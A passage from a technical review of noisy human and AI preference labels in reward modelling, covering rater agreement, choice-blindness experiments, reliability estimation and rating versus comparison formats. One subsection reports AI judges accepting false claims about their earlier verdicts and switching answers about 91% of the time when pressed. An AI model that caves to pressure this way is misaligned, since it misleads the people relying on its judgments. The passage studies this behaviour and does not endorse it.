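This estimate is uncertain because each accuracy, measured on 2,000 held-out pairs, has a standard error of about one point, and because some of the paper's other figures are hard to explain. Labels from a teacher with a random final layer should contain almost no useful information, yet ABC-Align gained five points when it used them. It also did better with the Qwen teacher than with the more accurate Llama teacher. In a separate test with 10% random flips and 5% human labels, the method reached only about 0.68, though that setting should be easier than the one where it reached 0.77. The general pattern that pooling helps with good teachers and hurts with bad ones is more trustworthy than any single difference.

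### Errors that depend on the answer

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *CleanRM* whether a reward model could recover from planted errors that were more common on some answers than on others. They turned the scores in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into yes-or-no labels on single answers, similar to a user's likes. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest, using a separate model trained on the unaltered labels to set each label's chance of being flipped.

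Their method first uses the clean labels to estimate two error rates for each answer, the chance that it would be marked bad if it were good and the chance that it would be marked good if it were bad. It fits these rates so that the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar answers. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss, which works like the correction for random flips described earlier but uses each answer's own rates.

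The table shows how well the reward models predicted clean test labels, measured by R². R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
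| Correction with separate rates for each answer | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Unlike ranking accuracy, R² gets worse when predictions shrink toward 50%, so even a single error rate should improve R² somewhat. A single rate achieved about half of the full method's gain on HelpSteer, 40% on UltraFeedback and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rest of the gain came from treating answers differently.

Letting the rates vary from answer to answer seems to have contributed more to that advantage than having separate rates for good and bad answers. A rival method in the paper's tests also uses clean labels to estimate separate rates for good and bad answers, but does not otherwise vary them from answer to answer. It scored 0.076, 0.422 and 0.702 on the three datasets, close to the results with a single rate.

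#### Larger models and the policies trained from them

Making the model larger helped less than correcting for the errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, uncorrected reward models based on Llama 3.1 scored 0.635 with 8 billion parameters and 0.673 with 70 billion. With the correction, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.776. Results for Qwen3 were similar, with uncorrected scores of 0.611 at 8 billion parameters and 0.670 at 32 billion, and a corrected score of 0.764 for the smaller model. These tests cover models up to ten times the size of those Shen and colleagues used, but they don't repeat the earlier experiment, because both the errors and the labels differed in kind.

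Pan and colleagues also trained policies with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models and gave them prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An AI judge marked each answer safe or unsafe. For a policy based on Qwen3, the share of safe answers rose from 67% with the uncorrected reward model to 79% with the corrected one on HarmBench, and from 29% to 52% on a test of toxic content. For a Llama policy, it rose from 52% to 70% on HarmBench and from 40% to 58% on the toxic content test. In this case, the label errors affected the policies' answers as well as the reward model's scores.

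The comparison doesn't include reward models trained on entirely clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the total harm the correction repaired. It also doesn't include a run with the same number of flips spread evenly, which would show how much worse errors are when they cluster on certain answers. The clustering may also have been unusually easy to correct, because a model's predictions determined the flip rates, and another model reading the same text could learn the pattern. A human rater's mistakes may depend on things that aren't in the text, such as what the rater knows about the subject.

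## Repeated labels and how far people agree with others and themselves

Planting errors in a dataset shows how much harm they do. To estimate how many errors real raters make, researchers instead collect several judgments of the same item, from different raters or from one rater at different times.

### Agreement between raters

The agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected come from the early years of RLHF for language models. The rates usually quoted for OpenAI's work are about 73% for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and around 75% for an earlier project on summaries. The lowest rate, 63%, is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters of HH-RLHF, as Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions*.

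Agreement rates in newer studies are no higher. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI raters about 64%. When Wu had 50 online workers judge pairs from HH-RLHF, they picked the dataset's recorded winner only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To turn agreement into a flip rate, suppose that each pair has one better answer and that two raters each miss it with probability e, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

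agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

The table compares this with the case where the second party is always right, so that every disagreement is the rater's error.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Flip rate if both err equally | Flip rate if the second party is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF raters and Anthropic's researchers | 63% | 25% | 37% |
| Human raters and domain experts | 70% | 18% | 30% |
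| AI raters and domain experts | 64% | 24% | 36% |
| Online workers and HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 33% | 44% |

Both columns overstate the errors if some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Wu estimates the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10% to 15%. That is consistent with 63% agreement between researchers and raters only if taste explains much of the remaining disagreement or the researchers made errors far more often than the raters.

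### Why careful readers disagree

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreement. They drew 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three members of their lab, all experienced with RLHF, judged the pairs again and noted their reasons. Besides picking a winner, they could say both answers were good or both bad.

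By majority vote, the annotators preferred the originally rejected answer in 25% of pairs and called both answers bad in another 25%. They therefore reversed the original choice in at least a third of the pairs where they picked a winner, close to the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

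Yeh and colleagues then sorted the problem pairs by cause:

| Source of unreliability | Example | Share of low-agreement pairs | Share of pairs with two bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | The user wants date ideas other than board games, and the winning answer talks only about board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question with little context | What to visit in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
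| Different criteria | One answer asks about the user's needs, the other names a reading app straight away | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people, which some readers find useless and others slightly helpful | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | Both help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | Neither answer understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

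Among the low-agreement pairs, 94% involved subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% involved a clear mistake. Mistakes may be more common in HH-RLHF as a whole, because the published breakdown doesn't cover the 25% of pairs that the three careful readers reversed. When the original rater has made an obvious mistake, the three readers will usually agree that the other answer is better, so the pair will be in that 25% and not in the low-agreement group.

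For the pairs with two bad answers, the original raters still had to pick a winner, so their choice may have been close to random or have depended on some minor detail. Asking more people to pick a winner would show that they disagree, but not that they disliked both answers.

The study is small, and its three readers came from the lab that sorted the causes, so its percentages are best treated as rough estimates for one older dataset.

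### Judging the same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rare measure of how often people repeat their own judgments of chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used stored information about them and one that did not. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

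They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where their first preference was strong (74%) and in 17 of the 29 where it was slight (59%). With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance, and the overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. The answer scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

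The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because slight ones were less consistent. Its reported accuracy of 72.8% therefore comes from 291 relatively clear pairs, fewer than half of the 673 in which participants picked a winner.

The earlier formula also works for one rater who judges the same pair twice. If her errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, 68% consistency implies a flip rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect reward model would match 80% of her answers, so repeat consistency isn't a ceiling on a reward model's accuracy.

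Other assumptions give quite different flip rates for the same 68%:

| Assumption | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and equally likely on every pair | 20% |
| She also repeats a fifth of her answers from memory | 28% |
| She guesses on 64% of pairs and never errs on the rest | 32% |
| Errors are as in the first row, but one real preference in ten has changed | 16% |

A rater who remembers clicking A may click A again even if the first click was a mistake, so memory can hide errors. Three days is a short gap, and people may easily remember answers about their own lives.

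Self-agreement can also make a rater look more accurate than she is when some pairs are harder than others. If she guesses on the hard pairs, she will match her earlier guess half the time, so she looks more consistent than if she made the same number of errors spread evenly across all pairs. But counting half of her guesses as errors may overstate her error rate if the two answers are about equally good.

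Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. If someone learns something between her two answers, both may correctly report what she thought when she gave them.

Stable bias, like that of the short-sighted simulated teacher, doesn't lower repeat consistency at all.

### When a changed answer may be a changed view

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied repeated choices on a larger scale, but they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, not which AI output was better. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order.

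The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. A person who departs 20% of the time gives the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions 68% of the time, so the least stable kidney choices were about as unstable as the judgments of chatbot answers.

People were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the facts were more evenly balanced. They were also less consistent if they weighed many facts or took longer to decide. This pattern fits with errors that become more common as two options get closer in value, rather than errors that are equally likely on every comparison.

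Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether people changed how they decided. The models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

Either pattern could be noise or a real change. A person who considers fewer facts in later sessions may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to her. A developer would want to ignore the effects of fatigue and learn from a change in what she considers important, but can't tell which it was from her choices alone. Repeating questions within a session helps a little, because people are less likely to revise their values within minutes than over several days.

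Bradley-Terry models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. But the models were tested on the same people's answers, so some of the extra errors may have been in the test labels rather than in the models.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

A rater may not have a preference to report at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base this argument on survey research, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They distinguish four kinds of response:

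- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or the way someone carried it out.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's actual values or tastes.

They looked for these in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases where a person had given the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

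The analysis included only cases where the scores had changed, so its 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also relies on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference. And a person may use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next, even if she would make the same choice between two answers each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor. Here the wording seems to have affected the judgment, and asking again with the same wording wouldn't reveal that effect.

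The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistency isn't only random error around a shared view, because removing raters who differed only in that way shouldn't shift the average.

Part of this link could come from the scale, however. Scores near the top have less room to vary than scores in the middle, so high scores could make a rater look consistent. For example, someone who scores every request between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points. Removing raters also changes some close majorities by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

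### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone replaced their choice. The test adapts an experiment on choice blindness, in which people pick one of two photographs of faces. The experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph, and they explain why they chose it.

Each of the 50 online workers judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, they saw only their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

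Their explanations were more mixed than this figure suggests:

| Content of the explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Gave general praise that could fit either answer | 35.5% |

More than a third of the explanations still described the original choice, so those participants apparently remembered something about the answer they had liked. Only about a fifth were clear defenses of the answer the participant had rejected. AI systems first sorted the explanations, and the figures in the first two rows depend on how strictly those systems applied the categories.

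The 91% result shows that people pay little attention to a choice once they have made it, or are reluctant to object. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence that a rater had a settled preference. The figure is not a flip rate, because participants didn't choose again. The experiment also differs from ordinary data collection, where nobody replaces a rater's choice after she has made it.

#### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

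Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model judged 200 pairs, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

Some models seemed to rely on their own written reasons, which were still in the conversation. When their first reply contained only a choice, four of the 15 models accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

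Pressure had a much stronger effect. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. So an AI judge that gives the same verdict twice may still change it when someone disagrees. These results don't show how newer models would behave.

#### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the third experiment, Wu planted errors by flipping random shares of the HH-RLHF labels, then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. These results fall on either side of the theoretical prediction, which is that small gaps halve at 25% planted flips, whatever the original flip rate.

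Accuracy changed much less. With 30% of the labels flipped, the smaller model lost 4.5 percentage points on held-out pairs, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

Another test conflicts with the theory that errors on close pairs, those with small reward gaps, should do the least harm. Wu flipped all the labels in either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the learned signal, while flipping the clearest pairs left it mostly intact. An unsure rater would get about half the labels right, so flipping all of them is a poor model of hesitant raters. But that doesn't explain why flipping the clearest pairs did so little damage. The result needs repeating on other datasets.

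### Estimating reliability without correct answers

When several raters judge many of the same pairs, a statistical method published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 can estimate how reliable each rater is from the pattern of agreement among them, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 58% of pairs and with rater 3 equally often, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent and each pair has a correct answer, only rater 1 can be much better than chance. The figures fit an accuracy of 90% for rater 1 and 60% for each of the others.

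Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this method to prepare preference data. It alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current estimates of the raters' reliability, calculate how likely each possible verdict on each pair is to be the true one.
2. Given those probabilities, estimate again how often each rater reports A, B or a tie when the truth is A, B or a tie.

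The steps repeat until the estimates settle. In the example, if rater 1 picks A and the other two pick B, rater 1's label gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and each of the other labels divides those odds by 1.5, leaving 4 to 1. The method therefore chooses A, the label from the one reliable rater, over the majority's B.

Huang and colleagues used this method to estimate rater reliability in MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and in a version of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 comparisons. Average reliability was 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. Each score averages a rater's accuracy on true wins for A, true wins for B and true ties, so someone who is always right about winners but never declares a tie gets only 0.67. The averages therefore don't mean that more than a third of the labels are wrong. The HelpSteer2 figure is less certain because that dataset doesn't identify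 its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of judgments as one person.

The method also found more ties than a plain average of the votes did: 29% of pairs instead of 12% in MultiPref, and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2. The researchers removed the tied pairs and gave less weight to other pairs on which reliable raters disagreed.

This raised the win rate of a Llama policy trained on MultiPref with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. Leaving out the pairs on which raters said they were least confident raised it to 45.2%, about half of that gain. But the full method lowered a Qwen policy's score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

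#### What one true preference leaves out

The method assumes that each comparison has one true verdict. Huang and colleagues describe this verdict as a statistical summary of diverse opinions, not an objectively correct answer, but the calculation still treats every departure from it as unreliability.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. Half of the pairs compare a short answer with a detailed one, and all raters agree on the other half. With enough raters, the method will treat the majority's preference as correct. It will estimate the majority's accuracy at 100% and the minority's at 50%, the same as guessing. The minority's votes will therefore get no weight, even on the pairs where everyone agrees.

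If a minority of raters disagrees with the majority on more than half of the pairs, the minority's estimated accuracy falls below 50%. The method will then count their votes for one answer as evidence for the other.

If most raters believe a confident false claim, the few who check it will also look unreliable. A handful of pairs with verified answers would help catch such mistakes, but they can't show whose taste is correct.

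### Noise estimates for public datasets

Most public datasets have only one judgment per item, so researchers sometimes estimate the noise with a program. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels which a trained classifier's predictions strongly contradict. They reported these shares:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
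|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab measures how well a classifier can predict the labels, which depends on the classifier, the task and the form of the data as well as on the raters' errors. Its results therefore don't show that HelpSteer's raters made a tenth as many errors as HH-RLHF's. A bias that the classifier can learn, such as a preference for long answers, makes labels predictable, so Cleanlab will tend not to flag them. It may also flag labels that reflect a minority taste as errors.

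The form of the data probably inflates the estimate for HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports. They seem to have split each pair and labeled the winner good and the loser bad. But both answers in a pair can be good, or both bad, so some of these labels would be wrong even where the original comparison was right.

This alone can produce many apparent errors. Suppose that the answers in each pair are random draws from the same range of quality and that the better one always wins. An answer that is better than 70% of the others will then win 70% of its comparisons. A classifier given the exact quality of each answer, but not of its opponent, is most accurate when it predicts that the top half win and the bottom half lose. It will still contradict 25% of the labels, even though every comparison is correct. Cleanlab may not flag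 all of these labels as errors.

The 47.8% estimate for SHP is hard to believe as a rate of random flips. A dataset with that many flips would need about 500 times as many labels as a clean one, by the earlier 1/(1 − 2e)² rule. For HH-RLHF, repeated judgments are better evidence of label noise than the Cleanlab score, although both mix labeling errors with differences in taste.

### Disagreement as information about a divided public

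Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault. If people want different things from a chatbot, a reward model should learn that they disagree, and pooling their votes into a single Borda-count ranking discards that information.

The reasons for disagreement that Yeh and colleagues found support this view. Their expert readers took notes but still disagreed about whether an answer should be quick or precise and how much harm was too much. Wu also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found diverging preferences in more than 30% of examples and attributed them more to systematic factors than to random noise.

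Still, finding a reason for a disagreement doesn't show that people would stand by their answers. Having the same people judge the same items again is a better test. If independent random errors caused all disagreement, people would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. If they disagree with themselves less often, some of the differences between them must persist across repeated judgments.

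For example, suppose that raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time. Two raters with the same underlying preference would agree 80% of the time, and two with opposite preferences would agree 20% of the time. An overall rate of 65% therefore means two raters have the same preference in 75% of cases and opposite preferences in 25%.

The kidney study comes closest to passing this test. Keswani and colleagues chose their repeated comparisons from a pilot study in which the level of disagreement between people varied widely, and participants still gave their own usual answer 80% to 94% of the time. At least some of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences in values.

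The case is weaker for chatbot answers. If a person scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, her scores don't represent the views of a section of the public, and a reward model trained on them alone would learn mostly noise. Lasting differences between people can also come from firmly held mistakes, and repeated judgments don't distinguish these from differences in taste.

None of these studies measured both how far people agree with each other and how far they agree with themselves on the same chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each person judged answers to their own questions, so nobody else judged the same pairs. Yeh and colleagues had three people judge each pair, but each person judged it only once. It is therefore still unknown how much of the disagreement in chatbot preference data reflects real differences of opinion.

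## Human experiments that change the form of the answer

Some researchers have asked people to judge the same outputs in two formats, then trained a reward model on each set of answers. These experiments can show whether richer answers help when they come from real raters, who may get tired or confused by a complicated form. But changing the format usually also changes the time per answer, the error rate or the loss function, and any of these can be the cause of a difference between the reward models.

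### Ratings and comparisons that contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had online workers judge answers written by Alpaca, a small chatbot. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' judgments of each item, then checked whether the ratings and the comparisons led to the same preference in each of 500 pairs.

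| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other a winner. Where both produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases. The overall agreement of 41% is not much better than the 33% expected by chance from two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins.

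That doesn't show that the format caused the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have produced about as much disagreement as changing the worker. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a single worker's judgments are noisier than a majority's.

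The researchers also tried a third format, in which people rated both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at them side by side. These ratings contradicted the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. Seeing the answers together may change what people look for. In one case, the workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the workers who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. But the researchers didn't have new workers repeat the same format, so ordinary noise could explain much of the 58%.

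#### How the format changes the winner

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label. The policy, Alpaca, wrote 64 answers to each of 553 instructions and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. People compared these answers with those of OpenAI's DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| Labels used to train the reward model | Gain when people compare answers | Gain when people rate answers |
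|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons wins clearly when people compare the answers, and the one trained on ratings wins narrowly when they rate them. Each win rate has a standard error of up to two points, so the second result is better treated as no clear difference. Ratings also seem to be a less sensitive test, because they produced more ties in the 500 pairs, and each tie counts as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%.

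Still, people judged the same policies in both formats, and a six-point lead in one disappeared in the other, so the result of an evaluation can depend on its format. The experiment is much weaker evidence about which labels are better for training, because the training labels came from GPT-3.5 rather than people, there were 46,500 comparisons but only 24,600 ratings, and the loss functions differed. GPT-3.5 also judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. This removed some noise from the comparisons but not from the ratings.

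### The same raters using both formats

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompts, answers and raters the same. Raters first graded both answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote their reasons. Most pairs had three to five raters.

With this procedure, the formats agreed closely, and preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This suggests that much of the contradiction in Bansal and colleagues' data came from using different people and showing them the answers separately. But the raters had just graded both answers and may have wanted their choices to match their ratings. The researchers also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removes some contradictions.

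Comparisons captured some differences that the ratings missed. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The researchers dropped pairs on which raters disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw preferences to 0.878. Part of this rise is automatic, because keeping the most similar votes removes disagreement whether it comes from carelessness or taste.

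Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

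With 2,985 test items, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the best model trained on comparisons was about as good as the one trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

This is the most trustworthy test of ratings against comparisons in this group, because the raters and the material stayed the same. The loss function still had to change, since grades and choices need different formulas. Raters also graded the answers before comparing them, so the study can't show how good the comparisons would have been without that step. A developer who collects only comparisons saves the grading time but may get less careful choices.

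### Ratings and comparisons in the same amount of time

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), twenty participants trained simulated robots for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons, in random order. Seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to move and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. They judged video clips of one to two seconds, and the ratings had only two grades, good and bad.

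On average, participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which is about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons per session. Each answer can carry at most one bit in either format, so the ratings could supply about 60% more information. In the questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and difficult, although they liked the two methods equally.

Policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues also report that ratings had a consistent advantage among the best three participants in the cheetah and swimmer tasks, but this is weak evidence because those participants were chosen after the results were known. One cheetah policy trained on ratings ended with a reward below −10, while most others ended above 20, so a single participant can change the average of seven.

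The number of answers and the loss function both changed with the format, and the error rates may have changed too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a rating is more useful than a comparison. It does help a developer who wants to know what half an hour of someone's time can achieve in each format, at least for short clips of simple robots. The difference in speed may not apply to chatbots, because reading two long answers to a tax question takes far longer than watching two short clips.

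#### How many grades to offer

White and colleagues also varied the number of grades from two to eight on the cheetah task. They ran each setting three times, and one author gave all the ratings. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to use very fine scales consistently.

Results from simulated teachers in the same paper cast some doubt on this explanation. These teachers made no errors, yet extra grades improved the policy only on a two-legged walking task and made it worse on a four-legged one, so human inconsistency can't have caused that decline. White and colleagues suspect the cause was how they set the boundaries between grades, which they had spaced evenly over the possible range of rewards. If most clips fall into the same few grades, the extra ones add little. The human test may have had a similar problem, and its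 only rater knew the method well, so the test gives little guidance on the best scale for ordinary raters.

Their method allows for differences in how people use a scale. If a person calls 30% of clips bad, the method sets the boundary so that the lowest-scoring 30% of those clips count as bad. This corrects for strict and lenient raters, but only if they see similar clips.

#### Counting answers as well as time

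*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared pairwise choices with an interface for judging groups of clips. In sessions of about two hours, all but one of the experts expressed more preferences with the group interface, and their error rate was lower.

The researchers separated these effects in a simulation that fixed the number of preferences. Under that condition, group comparison with automatically selected clips did no better than pairwise comparison, so its earlier advantage had come from collecting more preferences. The interactive version still did better, perhaps because its comparisons were more useful. None of the human experiments described here controlled for the number of preferences in this way.

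An older study, *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), has the opposite imbalance. Each worker judged ten paintings by pairwise comparison, magnitude score and stars. On average, workers rated the ranking from their comparisons 4.3 out of 5 for how well it reflected their preferences, but that ranking used 45 answers, while the other two formats used ten each.

### Marking the errors in a text

A rater can also mark which part of an answer is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a qualification test to select 15 online workers, who judged long answers to factual questions in two formats. In one, the workers marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. In the other, they compared four answers to the same question in pairs.

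Both formats took about six minutes per question and paid the same, so the researchers controlled for time and raters. In those six minutes, though, a worker examined either one answer closely or four answers more quickly.

Two workers marked each of 300 examples. They agreed about relevance on 83% of sentence parts, about factual errors on 92% of sentences, and about completeness on 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement for pairwise comparisons, which they attribute to the vaguer standard of that task. To pick the better of two answers, a worker has to decide how much a false date matters compared with a missing detail. When workers mark errors instead, the developer makes that decision later by choosing how much weight each kind of error gets.

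The reward models were also better at predicting the specific judgments than overall preferences. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. Both used the same type of language model and the same loss, but the completeness labels came from a program that used the workers' corrections to check how much of the relevant information each answer contained. A program applies its rule consistently, so its labels are easier to predict than people's choices.

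#### Why the policies improved

The policy trained with separate rewards for each kind of error made fewer factual errors and gave more complete answers than the policy trained on overall preferences. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, its answers were more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. When workers judged overall quality, they preferred it on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other policy on 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied, a difference that could easily be chance.

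The richer format also changed how the policy received its rewards. Three reward models replaced one, and the policy received some rewards after each sentence or part of a sentence instead of once at the end. This timing can matter even without new human judgments. In a test on toxic language, Wu and colleagues used the same automatic toxicity detector to score either the whole text or the change after each sentence. The average worst toxicity score fell from 0.130 with a single reward to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. The training settings also differed slightly because the researchers tuned each version separately.

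Some of the improvement in the question-answering task may therefore come from more frequent rewards rather than from what the raters reported. The result supports the method as a whole, including the marking, the separate reward models and the timing, but it can't show how much the marking contributed.

### How strength of preference enters the loss

A rating of "much better" is more informative than "better" only if the loss distinguishes between them. Let d be the learned score of the winner minus that of the loser, and σ(d) the Bradley-Terry probability for that gap. The table shows how strongly four losses push to increase d after a rater answers "much better".

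| Loss | Formula | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | −ln σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Margin of 3 | −ln σ(d − 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 3 | −3 ln σ(d) | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 95% | −0.95 ln σ(d) − 0.05 ln σ(−d) | 0.22 | −0.04 |

The margin keeps widening the reward gap until it is well above 3. The weight makes one strong preference count as much as three ordinary ones. The soft label, like the 95% target in the robot studies, narrows any gap above about 2.9.

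Wang and colleagues found that the weight raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, while the margin made no difference. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the raters, pairs and basic model stayed the same, but it doesn't prove that extra expressiveness caused the gain. Raters probably make fewer mistakes on pairs where they see a large difference, so giving those pairs more weight also reduces the influence of noise.

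The benefit didn't clearly carry over to policies. Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on the preferences with DPO, and the policies' Arena-Hard scores were 52.8 with the winner only, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weight. The uncertainty on each score was almost three points.

#### Learning what "much better" means

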